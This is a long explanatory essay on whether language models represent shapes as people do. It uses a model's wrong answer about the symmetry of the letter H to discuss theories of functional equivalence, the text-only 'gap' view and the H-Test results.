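# Do language models represent things as people do, and what do their failures show?

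## The letter H test and the terms it needs

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether these programs represent things as people do. A model that did so would, when describing a letter or a room, have something inside it that stands for that thing and lets the model work out what else must be true. The disagreement is often about cases where a model describes a thing correctly and then gets an easy consequence wrong.

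*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) opens with a user asking a model to describe the letter H. The model correctly describes two vertical lines of equal length joined by a horizontal line. The user then asks whether H is symmetric along the horizontal axis. The model incorrectly replies that it is not, because folding the letter along that axis would make the two vertical lines overlap "while the horizontal bar would remain separate".

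Folding a sheet of paper along the crossbar of an H drawn on it shows why this is wrong. The top half of each upright lands on its bottom half, and the bar lies in the crease. Ink lands on ink everywhere, which is all that symmetry about a line requires. The question's wording is a little loose, since "along" an axis could also suggest a fold from left to right, but the answer is wrong on that reading too. With a vertical crease through the middle of the bar, the left upright lands on the right one, and the left half of the bar lands on the right half.

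The model's answer might have been defensible because its description never gives the height of the bar, and many typefaces set the bar slightly above the middle, so the top and bottom halves don't quite match. But the model doesn't use this point in its reply, and the plain schoolbook H has its bar in the middle.

### What follows from the shape of an H

A person who can picture an H can get several facts from the same picture:

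- It folds onto itself top to bottom.
- It folds onto itself left to right.
- It looks the same after a half turn.
- After a quarter turn it looks like a capital I with serifs, the short strokes across the top and bottom.
- Without its crossbar it is two parallel lines.

The model's description lists only the parts of the letter, but all five facts follow from it if the bar is at mid-height. They are easy to check on a grid of three rows of three cells, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper, where H is 101, 111, 101. Reversing the order of the rows changes nothing, and neither does reversing each row from left to right. Doing both is a half turn, so that changes nothing either. Reading down the columns gives 111, 010, 111, which is an I with serifs. Blanking the middle cell leaves the two parallel lines. The letter N looks the same after a half turn but not after either reversal, so answering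 "symmetric" every time would be wrong for some letters.

People don't seem to have such facts already stored in memory. In *Inspecting Visual Mental Images*, Thompson, Kosslyn and colleagues (2008) asked 16 people to describe all 26 capitals as if for adult students who used another alphabet. The descriptions mentioned diagonal lines for 76% of the letters that had them, but never mentioned symmetry. The researchers then had 56 other people judge these properties, half of them looking at the letters and half imagining them with their eyes closed. The people imagining the letters made errors on only about 4% of the trials that asked about symmetry or enclosed spaces, the properties that descriptions leave out. Across both groups, judging symmetry took 844 milliseconds on average, compared with 597 for spotting a curved line, and led to the most errors of the four properties tested. So it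 isn't odd for a description of H to omit its symmetry, but the describer should be able to work it out when asked.

People fail at this kind of task too. In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) had 12 students imagine a capital H, turn it a quarter turn to the right and put a triangle on top, as wide as the figure. The result should look like a pine tree. Eight students made the changes correctly, to judge by their drawings, but only one of those eight named the tree from the mental image. Another student forgot to turn the H and reported a steeple, which fits the shape that student had imagined.

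The model's mistake might be of the steeple kind. If an H is folded along a vertical crease, the uprights overlap, half the bar sticks out to one side, and the folded paper is lopsided. On this generous reading, the reply describes a real fold but uses the wrong crease and the wrong criterion, since symmetry depends on whether the halves match, not whether the folded paper looks balanced. The text of the reply is also consistent with the model representing no fold at all and only producing words that tend to occur together in talk about folding and symmetry.

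The exchange raises the question of whether the correct description came from something inside the model that would also support the further steps. A downstream inference is a further conclusion that a system can draw from what it represents, such as that an H looks the same upside down. The five facts above are downstream inferences from the shape of an H.

### How much the exchange can show

The letter H transcript shows very little on its own, since it is a single, old exchange. Lee and Lim don't name the model that produced it, though they write of models "like ChatGPT" and ran most of their experiments in November and December 2023. They set the models' temperature to 0.7 in those experiments, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so the same question could get a different answer on a second try. Manifund's funding page for the project, *Seed of Thought Example. The "H"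 paradox*, presents the exchange as a starting point for research, which seems about the right weight to give it. The paper's measurements come from a separate set of ten tasks called H-Test, none of which involves folding a letter, and most of the text-only models scored near chance on them.

Models have changed a great deal since then. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) extended the method of Finke and colleagues with dozens of new items that require imagining letters and shapes, turning them and joining them. The best models identified the results better than 100 human participants did. A current model will probably get the folded H right, but that would prove about as little as the old failure, because the exchange has been on the web since 2024 and a newer model may have trained on it. The problem also persists in some models. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and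 colleagues, 2026) found that several openly available models can read a string of characters either way up but can hardly ever predict how it will read after a half turn.

### Inside a language model

Before a language model processes text, a fixed scheme cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. The model looks up each token in a table and does not receive the shapes of the letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) states that the model "does not directly observe the characters composing each token". A capital H standing alone is usually one token, but the token does not include the letter's uprights or bar, so any information the model has about the shape comes from training.

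The table gives the model a list of numbers for each token, which the model then revises in a series of steps called layers, drawing on the lists for the other tokens it has read. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) builds on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers, or about 57,000 numbers for every token. If a model holds anything like a picture of an H while it answers, researchers will have to find it in these hidden states.

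A text-only model trains on text without images, so it learns what letters look like from descriptions and from any pictures people have typed out of characters. A vision-language model also trains on images. McCarty and Morales explain that developers commonly build one by joining an existing text model to an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and then training the two together. The leading companies tend not to disclose how they build theirs, so it is often hard to know how much a particular model learned from images.

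Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, in text made up of reasoning tokens. Working in several written steps lets a model reach a conclusion that it might miss in one. On McCarty and Morales's imagined-letter task, GPT-5 scored below the human average when allowed the fewest reasoning tokens and above it when allowed the most.

### Representations, and how to look for them

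A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something and is available to guide what the system does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to be a representation. First, the state carries information about some feature, meaning that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature, as seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about fire. Second, the system can exploit that information. Third, exploiting it makes robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour that holds up under small changes in the circumstances. Fourth, the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

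Yetman uses a map of Toronto as an example. The map meets all four conditions for someone who finds their way with it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk, even though it carries the same information in both cases. The map also carries information about the ink the printing company had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's route depends on that information. Similarly, a hidden state that happens to vary with the height of the bar in an H represents that height only if something the model does, such as answering questions about folding, depends on that state in the right way.

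Representations with the same content can differ in format, the kind of code they use. In a pictorial format, which psychologists also call depictive, parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing and keep their spatial relations. The grid of ones and zeros is pictorial for any system that keeps its rows and columns in place. A propositional format is language-like and describes a thing by its properties and relations, such as "two uprights of equal length, with a bar joining their midpoints". Either format can be used to work out that H is symmetric. This can be done with the grid by flipping the rows and comparing the result with the original, while the description requires reasoning that a bar joining the midpoints leaves as much upright above it as below. Two representations can yield the same conclusions with different amounts of work, and whether they then count as equivalent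 depends on the kind of equivalence meant.

Researchers look for representations in a model mostly by two methods. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a property from the model's hidden states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a probe that predicts whether a vision system is looking at a cat without access to the image. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is only the first of Yetman's conditions. The second method is ablation, in which researchers remove part of a hidden state, or set it to zero, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ablation is one of a group of interventions that, according to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), reveal whether a model uses a feature. With the letter H, a probe might find the height of the bar in the hidden states,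 and an ablation could then test whether the answer about folding depends on it.

### Three views, and the question of experience

Lee and Lim think that training on text leaves a gap, and Magnan and Kozlowski recently made the stronger claim that a text model has "no internal mechanism for continuous form, orientation, or clearance". Other researchers think that models have representations that serve the same function as human ones, a view that could be supported by Yetman's argument that representations drive at least part of what models do. McCarty and Morales suggest that models may reach answers like ours using different representations, which are language-like where most people would use a mental picture. These positions are partly compatible, since a model could, for instance, have a gap in its grasp of shape and still represent much else.

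All three concern what representations do. Whether a model has any experience when it processes the letter H is a separate question. Lee and Lim draw on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has all the descriptive knowledge about colour vision but has lived in a black and white room, and who seems to learn something new when she first sees colour. They apply such ideas to language models only metaphorically. The symmetry of H differs from the look of a colour because a person can work it out from a verbal description, without picturing the letter, and know it just as well as by seeing it.

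Some people may solve such tasks without forming a mental image. People with aphantasia report that they cannot call up mental pictures, yet according to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, they match or beat comparison groups for accuracy on mental rotation, though they often take longer. Researchers dispute whether they use unconscious images or some other strategy, such as talking themselves through the problem. Researchers can still measure their accuracy and response times without settling what they experience.

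## What would make two representations functionally equivalent

Two people who agree that an H is symmetric may have taken different amounts of time to decide, and may make mistakes on different letters. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several standards for how much must match before two people's representations count as equivalent, some much stricter than others.

### An H in coordinates and in words

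The standards are easier to compare with two representations of the same H at hand. One places the letter on graph paper, with the middle of the crossbar at (0, 0):

- left upright: from (−1, −2) to (−1, 2)
- right upright: from (1, −2) to (1, 2)
- crossbar: from (−1, 0) to (1, 0)

Folding the bottom half up along the crossbar sends each point (x, y) to (x, |y|), where |y| means y without any minus sign. The foot of the left upright, (−1, −2), lands on its top, (−1, 2). Every other point on the lower half of either upright also lands on ink in the upper half, so the two halves coincide. The crossbar stays where it is because it lies on the fold, at y = 0. If the bar were half a unit higher, from (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), folding along y = 0 would press blank paper against most of it, because there is no ink between the uprights at y = −0.5.

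The other representation is a description: two vertical lines of equal length, with a horizontal line joining their midpoints. The symmetry follows from this as well, with some school geometry:

1. The bar joins the midpoints, so a crease along the bar crosses each upright at its midpoint.
2. The bar is horizontal and the uprights are vertical, so the crease meets them at right angles.
3. A fold at right angles to a line lays one part of the line along the other.
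4. A midpoint divides a line into equal parts, so the two parts end at the same place.
5. The bar lies in the crease and doesn't move.
6. The letter has no other strokes, so ink meets ink everywhere.

### Weak equivalence and levels of analysis

The least demanding standard is weak equivalence, which requires only that two systems give the same output for the same input. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn contrasts it with a stricter standard, strong equivalence, in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A program that applies the folding map and a student who works through the six steps are weakly equivalent as long as their answers agree. A lookup table, which stores questions and answers but no shapes, is also weakly equivalent to them if its answers match theirs. The table would need only 130 entries to cover five yes-or-no questions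 about each of the 26 capital letters.

The table soon becomes impractical when questions combine several changes. In the pine tree task of Finke and colleagues, students turned an H and then added a triangle. If there are five possible changes to a letter, there are 125 sequences of three changes, or 3,250 across the alphabet, and the table needs an entry for each. In *Thinking Visually*, Kirby and Kosslyn (1990) make a similar point about the enclosed space in a capital A. A person can imagine the letter and find the triangle, but a list of the letter's properties would include the triangle only if someone had thought to put it there. They count this as an advantage of pictorial formats over propositional ones. The six steps above suggest that it is only an advantage over lists without rules for reasoning, since the description of H doesn't mention folding either.

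A test can only sample the possible inputs, and the sample may be misleading. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits single and double electrical pulses. The double pulse normally comes before the single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. A program could easily reproduce this behaviour, but it would reveal almost nothing about the box, which is sending English words in Morse code. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German words instead, the regularity would disappear and the program would no longer match the box's output.

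Two systems that produce the same outputs match at only one level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For the folded H, the problem is whether the letter matches itself across a line. The coordinate map and the verbal derivation are different algorithms for solving it, and either could run on neurons or on chips.

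*The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) lists similar schemes by Allen Newell, Pylyshyn and John Anderson. Pylyshyn illustrates his with a calculator. If its printing is faint, its mechanical and electrical parts explain why. If it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast, its method explains why. To show that its outputs are logarithms, one has to consider what its symbols stand for.

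### Informational and computational equivalence

The next two standards compare representations by what can be inferred from them. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. The two versions of H don't quite meet this standard. Anyone with the coordinates can produce the description, but the description fits an H of any size or proportions, so the coordinates can't be inferred from it. The two would be informationally equivalent if the description added that the uprights are 4 units long and 2 units apart, with the middle of the bar at (0, 0).

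The description that Lee and Lim quote falls further short, because it omits the height of the bar, without which we can't tell whether the letter folds onto itself. But a model, like the people who described capitals for Thompson and colleagues, may have more information about a letter than it puts into words, so we have to compare the underlying representations, not the sentences.

Computational equivalence also requires that whatever follows quickly and easily from one representation follows quickly and easily from the other. The name is unfortunate, since effort belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, not his computational one. Larkin and Simon give the example of a text about two parallel lines and a third that crosses both. The crossing creates eight angles that the text doesn't mention. A reader has to deduce them from the text but can see them in a drawing. Similarly, a person who reads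 Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters will struggle with the same words in Roman ones, even though the two spellings carry nearly the same information.

Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are imprecise, because effort depends on the operations that a system has available. A program that can change signs and compare numbers needs only a few operations to fold the H's coordinates, but to use the description it would have to parse English and apply rules of geometry. A person may well find the printed coordinates harder to use than the description. Larkin and Simon note that smooth curves and peaks are obvious on a graph but hard to spot in a table of the same points, and most people would probably want to plot the H's six endpoints before answering. So whether the two versions of the H are computationally equivalent depends on the available operations. They aren't equivalent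 for most people or most programs, though the version that is easier for people may not be the one that is easier for programs.

Larkin and Simon wrote about representations on paper and blackboards. But according to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), the distinction goes back to the 1970s dispute about mental images, when Simon hoped to reduce the whole difference between images and sentences to a difference in efficiency. If that reduction works, asking whether a system has a picture of an H inside it amounts to asking which conclusions it can reach with little computation.

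### Strong equivalence

Strong equivalence requires two systems to reach the same outputs by the same steps. What counts as a step depends on a system's functional architecture, Pylyshyn's term for the basic operations it can perform without breaking them down further. The folding map and the verbal derivation fail this test even if their answers match, because they go through different steps.

Nobody can observe mental steps directly, so Pylyshyn proposes a test based on how much time or memory a process uses. Two processes are complexity equivalent if this use varies in the same way from one input to another. Total time doesn't matter, since one machine may be faster. Suppose two people search a list of the alphabet for a given letter, one starting at A and the other at Z. Both need 13.5 steps on average across the 26 letters, but the first reaches H at step 8 and the second at step 19.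 Their step counts vary differently from letter to letter, so they aren't using the same process.

The H also illustrates this test. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, turning a figure upside down means moving 10,000 cells, whether the figure has three strokes or thirty. With a list of strokes, a three-stroke figure takes three reflections and at most nine comparisons to check whether the result matches the original, while a thirty-stroke figure takes thirty reflections and up to 900 comparisons. If the work a system does grows steeply as strokes are added, the grid is a poor model of what it does. Two systems whose work grows in the same way might still use different steps. Pylyshyn treats complexity equivalence as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

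### Second-order isomorphism

All the standards so far can apply to a single letter, but in 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed one that applies only to a set of things. They pointed out that a person's mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like their representation of a rectangle than their representation of a green flash. Similarities among the representations should match similarities among the things, a relation they called second-order isomorphism. When they asked people to judge how alike fifteen US states are in shape, judgements made from the names alone agreed closely with judgements made from outlines.

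For example, four letters can be written row by row on the three-by-three grid: H (101, 111, 101), U (101, 101, 111), I with serifs (111, 010, 111) and T (111, 010, 010). The table shows the number of cells in which each pair differs, so a low number means the letters are similar.

| | H | U | I | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **U** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| **I** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
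| **T** | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a system stores each letter as a pair of numbers: H as (0, 0), U as (0, 2), I as (4, 1) and T as (6, 1). The codes for H and U are 2 apart, as are those for I and T. The code for I is about 4.1 from those for H and U, and the code for T is about 6.1 from them. These distances reproduce the table almost exactly, yet (0, 0) contains no uprights and no bar, and you cannot work out from it how an H folds. So a representation can meet this standard very well and still support none of the interesting inferences about the letter H.

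The result also depends on the measure of similarity. By stroke count, H is closer to T than to I, because T has one fewer upright, while I has one fewer upright and one more bar. By cell count, H is closer to I. If orientation doesn't matter, H and I count as the same shape. The coordinates and the description of H could therefore count as equivalent or not, depending on how a researcher chose to compare letters in each format. Ku and colleagues still recommend collecting similarity judgements from language models to study their representations. Such judgements are useful evidence of how a model groups things, but they need to be combined with tests of what the model can do with each thing.

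### Anderson's argument about behaviour and format

These standards are harder to apply if experiments cannot reveal which format a system uses. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) criticised the arguments on both sides of the dispute about whether people have pictures in the mind, and argued that behaviour alone can never reveal the format. We cannot predict behaviour from a representation until we specify the processes that operate on it, and a suitable choice of processes can compensate for any difference in format.

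Let T be a process that operates on the states of one system, and let f translate those states into another format without loss, so that f⁻¹ translates them back. The second system can then use the process f∘T∘f⁻¹, which translates a state back, applies T, and translates the result. Suppose that whenever the first system is in state a, the second is in state f(a), and that they respond alike in those states. After one step, the first is in T(a) and the second is in f(T(f⁻¹(f(a)))), which equals f(T(a)). Their states still correspond after every further step, so the two systems give the same response to every question.

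The letter U makes a better example than H, because turning it upside down changes it. Let T change the sign of every y-coordinate, so that a bar at the bottom of the letter moves to the top. A system that works in words can start with two uprights and a bar "joining them at the bottom", translate this into coordinates, change the signs, and translate the result back to get "joining them at the top". But it doesn't need the coordinates, because f∘T∘f⁻¹ specifies only which description must follow which. A rule that swaps "bottom" and "top" produces the same description of the upside-down U.

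Anderson allowed that considerations such as parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, perhaps enough to show whether people have one code or two, but concluded that only decisive physiological data could establish whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional.

### What the critics answered

One answer is that translation takes time. A system that converts words into coordinates and back has to do so for every stroke, so its response times should rise with the number of strokes even if the flip itself takes no longer. A defender of the mimic can replace the translation with a direct rule, such as the one for "top" and "bottom", or assume that translation is extremely fast. Either change adds an assumption about the process, which may then give wrong predictions on other tasks. Pylyshyn observes that different laws of physics could, in principle, also make a flat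 earth consistent with every observation so far. Scientists don't accept such theories, because a theory with as many adjustable parts as data points explains nothing.

Memory is limited as well. Kirby and Kosslyn asked eight people to imagine a brick and keep adding bricks until they could no longer see all of them clearly. They managed 6.3 on average, with a range of four to nine. A system that stored the phrase "a row of twenty bricks" would have no trouble at seven, so a propositional theory has to add a limit to explain the result. A pictorial theory now looks more natural, although it also has to explain why the limit falls where it does, and the numbers come from people's own reports of clarity.

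Translation between the representations also has to be possible. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, disputed Anderson's assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. For example, a description of an H that omits the height of the bar can't be translated back into coordinates, because H's with bars at different heights get the same description. Anderson's argument still holds when translation loses no information, but real representations often leave things out.

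Pylyshyn's main reply is that different kinds of behaviour provide different kinds of evidence. Linguists treat a speaker's sentences as what a grammar should generate, and the speaker's judgements about those sentences as evidence of their structure. Similarly, a psychologist can treat people's answers as what a model should produce, and their response times or thinking aloud as evidence of how they produced those answers. A program that printed an answer and a plausible response time would match both sets of data, but it wouldn't explain the times, because the items people answer slowly wouldn't have been any harder for it to process.

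This reply assumes that response times are a fair measure of the number of steps. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can decide between models unless the states in a model correspond to types of brain state, so research on mental procedures has to proceed alongside research on the brain. Pylyshyn accepts part of this objection. A computer may be slow because the arm of its disk drive has further to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm, and a person told to imagine folding paper may reproduce the time that a real fold would take. But he argues that the assumption becomes more credible when other methods give the same results. That seems reasonable, but it means that the inference from time to format depends on accumulating evidence rather than on any single experiment.

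This argument applies differently to language models. A model usually passes each token through the same number of layers whether a question is easy or hard, so the time it takes to produce a one-word answer reveals little about difficulty. Difficulty is more likely to show in the number of reasoning tokens the model needs, or in the accuracy it loses when it has to answer at once. Anderson's exception for physiological data is also much easier to apply, because researchers can read every hidden state of an openly available model. They still have to find out which processes use those states, for the reason Anderson gave.

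### Conceptual role and the problem of holism

Anderson's point about processes has a counterpart in the philosophy of meaning. According to the conceptual-role account, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed in different versions, the content of a representation depends on its role in thinking, above all on the inferences that lead to it and from it. In the standard example, someone fully understands the word "and" if they infer A and B each from "A and B", and infer "A and B" from the two separately. Many cognitive scientists think of mental images this way, as brain states "individuated by their functional (and computational) role in cognition", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*.

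On this account, a state represents the shape of an H if it leads to the right conclusions about folding, turning and cutting it. Some versions count only steps of reasoning, while others, including Harman's, also count links to perception and action, such as recognising a printed H or drawing one. Two systems could reason about an H in the same way but differ in these links, which matters for models trained only on text.

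It is hard to specify which inferences count on this account. A chemist who sees an H may think of hydrogen. A Russian reader knows the same shape as the letter for the sound "n", and a type designer may think of stroke widths and spacing. If every inference contributes to content, no two people have the same representation of H, because no two people draw exactly the same inferences. Learning about hydrogen would also replace a person's representation of H with a different one. Philosophers call this the problem of holism, and Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that it was a serious one.

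Counting only some inferences as essential, perhaps those about shape and not those about chemistry, requires a way to separate them from the rest, and there is no agreed way to do so. W. V. Quine had already cast doubt on any sharp line between what belongs to a word's meaning and what is simply a well-known fact. Another option is to require similar roles instead of identical ones. Fodor and Lepore objected that this presupposes what it is meant to explain, because we can count the inferences two people share only if we already know that their thoughts are about the same things.

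This objection is weaker for an experiment on letters, because a researcher can define a task by a drawing and a correct answer without first deciding whether two systems have the same concept of an H. Equivalence then becomes relative to the tasks. The chemist's and the type designer's representations of H may be equivalent for folding but not for naming elements, and there is no further fact about whether they are equivalent independently of any task.

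Two systems that each closely resemble a third may resemble each other less. If system A agrees with system B on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and B agrees with system C on 90 of them, A and C may agree on only 80. In a longer chain of close matches, the first and last systems may have little in common. Researchers therefore need to compare each model directly with people, not just with another model that resembles people.

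### Inferences, costs and errors

Functional equivalence is therefore most useful as a comparison, over a stated set of tasks, of which inferences the systems draw, how much processing they need, and what pattern of errors they make. This standard is stricter than weak equivalence on the same tasks, because a lookup table with perfect answers would need the wrong amount of processing and would fail on new combinations. Systems could still meet it with different formats and steps, so it is looser than strong equivalence. That is an advantage if Anderson was even partly right, because a researcher can apply the standard without first establishing whether a system uses pictures or words.

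Errors belong in the comparison because they can distinguish systems with similar overall scores. Pylyshyn cites research by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton on children's subtraction, which found that mistakes that look careless follow rules. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will calculate 52 − 37 as 25, but will get 57 − 32 right. The pattern of answers reveals this procedure, which the child's overall score on a mixed test would not.

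Ku and colleagues describe a similar pattern in GPT-4, a model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. A person who counted the letters one by one would find the two lists about equally hard. GPT-4 probably did better on 30 because that number appears more often in text, which would mean that its answers depended partly on how common a number is and not only on the length of the list.

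Letters allow the same kind of test. S and Z, like N, look the same after a half turn but don't fold onto themselves along a horizontal or vertical line. A folds onto itself from left to right but looks different after a half turn. A system with only one label for each letter, "symmetric" or "not symmetric", would be wrong about either the fold or the turn for S, Z, N and A, but it could still answer every such question about H correctly.

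## The view that training on text leaves a gap

People write down only part of what they know. Someone who drinks tea every day knows roughly how far a cup can tip before it spills, but has probably never described it to anyone. For this reason, some researchers think that training on text leaves a gap. A text-only model learns from what people chose to write, whereas people also learn by seeing, hearing and handling things. These researchers therefore expect the model's representations to support fewer inferences than ours do, especially about things that seem too obvious to mention.

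### The octopus argument

In the best-known argument for this view, *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) claim that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the words themselves, and meaning is the link between those words and what someone intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns the patterns well enough to cut in and pose as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the person at the other end meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the octopus as a stand-in for models such as GPT-4.

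Part of this argument rests on a definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) gives the example of a translation system that uses a rich internal model of the world to interpret sentences. On Bender and Koller's definition, the system still works without meaning if it learned that model from language alone. Questions about folding an H can't test such a claim, because a system could answer all of them correctly and still lack meaning under that definition.

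The bear example is different because it involves a prediction about behaviour. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that the octopus would fail because it lacks some crucial information, but denies that language models in general must fail for the same reason. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) adds that people use language to store what they know, so a system that learns from language is learning about the world. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bears and sticks has much more relevant information than the octopus.

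The letter H supports the argument even less, because text can supply the information needed. A full description of the letter and a few rules of school geometry are enough to work out how it folds, and people have written both down many times. If a model gets the fold wrong, a lack of contact with the world can't be the whole explanation.

### The inside and the outside of a word

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, divide language differently. They call a word's meaning and function diegetic information, borrowing a term for what exists inside the world of a film. They call the shapes of its letters and the sounds of its syllables supradiegetic. Bender and Koller think that models get form without meaning, but Zimmerman and colleagues think that a model such as ChatGPT gets much of the meaning and misses the physical form. The two positions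 conflict less than they seem to, because by "form" Bender and Koller mean a sequence of symbols, which a model can receive as token numbers that have no look or sound.

A model that never sees what English words look like loses little of their meaning, since nothing about the shape of "cat" resembles a cat. But according to *One Image, No Tokens* (2026), the strokes and recurring parts of Chinese characters carry hints about meaning that Latin letters lack. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that receives images of the characters instead of token numbers, and reports that it learns more from limited data. A text-only model of Chinese may therefore miss some of the meaning as well as the look of the characters.

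Zimmerman and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on fourteen strings made from the letters H, O, I, R, A and D. For each string, they asked whether it was a palindrome, whether it would be symmetrical if folded to half its height, and whether it would be symmetrical if folded to half its length. ChatGPT got 30 of the 42 answers right and GPT-4 got 32. Both answered all three questions about H correctly. But ChatGPT answered that every individual letter, including R, folds onto itself both ways, so its correct answers about H are weak evidence that it can judge symmetry.

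GPT-4's mistakes are more informative. Its answers about whether a string would be symmetrical when folded to half its length matched its answers about palindromes for 13 of the 14 strings. For example, it counted RADAR as symmetrical, although the first R would land on another R facing the wrong way. GPT-4 seems to have used the spelling to answer a question about shape. After the researchers discussed the shapes of digits with it and asked again, it answered that HOIOH would be symmetrical when folded to half its height but H would not. These answers contradict each other, because a row of letters folds onto itself in this direction only if every letter in it does.

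Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has descriptive representations of letters, but that these are not functionally equivalent to ours because they do not "license the same set of downstream abilities". Fourteen strings are thin evidence for such a general claim, though the contradiction about H is the kind of failure we would expect if it were true. They also noticed a result that a lack of senses doesn't explain well. Both models called DARAR a palindrome, although the definition of a palindrome and the order of the letters are enough to tell that it isn't one, without seeing it. They allow that the models may have failed to reason from facts they had.

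### What Mary knows and what she lacks

Lee and Lim support the same view with Jackson's story of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Since she seems to learn something new when she first sees colour, they conclude that some knowledge depends on the senses. They infer that models, which have no senses, will fail at certain language tasks.

The story doesn't support that inference. Mary already knows every fact about colour vision that anyone could describe to her, so she can say which fruits are the same colour as a fire engine and which paints mix to make green. She may lack knowledge of what it is like to see red, but no question with a factual answer in words would reveal that. A model that gives the wrong answer about an H has a different problem, because it either lacks a fact that can be put into words or fails to use one. If language models were in Mary's position, they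 would pass Lee and Lim's tests.

Philosophers also dispute whether Mary learns anything new. Daniel Dennett, whom Lee and Lim cite, argues that physical processes can explain subjective experience, which leaves less for Mary to discover. Whichever side is right, Mary could work out the symmetry of the letter H. A closer comparison for a language model would be a Mary whose library has pages missing. She may or may not be able to work out what was on them, and only experiments can show how much is missing.

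### The H-Test

Lee and Lim tried to measure the gap with the H-Test, though its results are now out of date. In each of its ten tasks, a model sorts short texts into group A or group B. Depending on the task, the texts in group A contain a stray capital letter, start with a vowel, end with a punctuation mark, read the same backwards, end in "ly", spell out mathematical symbols, spell out numbers, rhyme, repeat a word or include a hyphenated word. The prompt contains 50 sorted examples, 25 from each group, but doesn't give the rule. Each task has 200 test items, half from each group, so guessing should score about 50%.

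Lee and Lim withheld the rules on purpose. If they had asked directly whether "elephant" starts with a vowel, a model could have answered by combining two memorised facts, that the word starts with E and that E is a vowel. The H-Test instead measures whether a model detects a pattern in the look or sound of words, so a model that has memorised the relevant facts about every item could still fail.

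| Model | Trained on images | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | no | 44.8% |
| Command Light | no | 47.1% |
| Luminous Supreme | no | 50.4% |
| J2 Ultra | no | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 52.3% |
| Claude 2 | no | 61.9% |
| Command | no | 65.0% |
| Claude 1 | no | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 75.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | yes | 76.2% |

Lee and Lim's main comparison covers the first six models. They report 60.4% for Claude 2, but its ten scores average 61.9%. The ten scores for Claude 3 Opus average 78.0%, also a little above the published figure. A model that guessed on all 2,000 items would average between about 48% and 52% in 95% of cases. Luminous Supreme and J2 Ultra fall within that range and GPT-3.5 is just outside it, but Claude 2 did far better than chance.

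The main comparison leaves out two other text-only models that did even better, Command and Claude 1. Command's result is odd because it scored exactly 100% on three tasks and exactly 50% on the other seven, and a model that always gives the same letter would score 50%. Claude 1's result is harder to dismiss. It did best on rhyme, scoring 89.5%, although a lack of hearing should have hurt it most there.

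Lee and Lim report that the usual remedies made little difference. LLaMA 2 did no better with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than with 13 billion. Giving models 50 examples instead of 4 barely changed average scores, and asking models to reason in writing before answering generally lowered those scores. In one case, the model had to notice that "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella." ends with a full stop, but it reasoned about whether umbrellas suggest indoor activities. Lee and Lim also gave GPT-3.5 extra training on about 1,000 sorted examples of each task in turn. The ten resulting models averaged between 47.7% and 52.9%, compared with 52.3% before the extra training.

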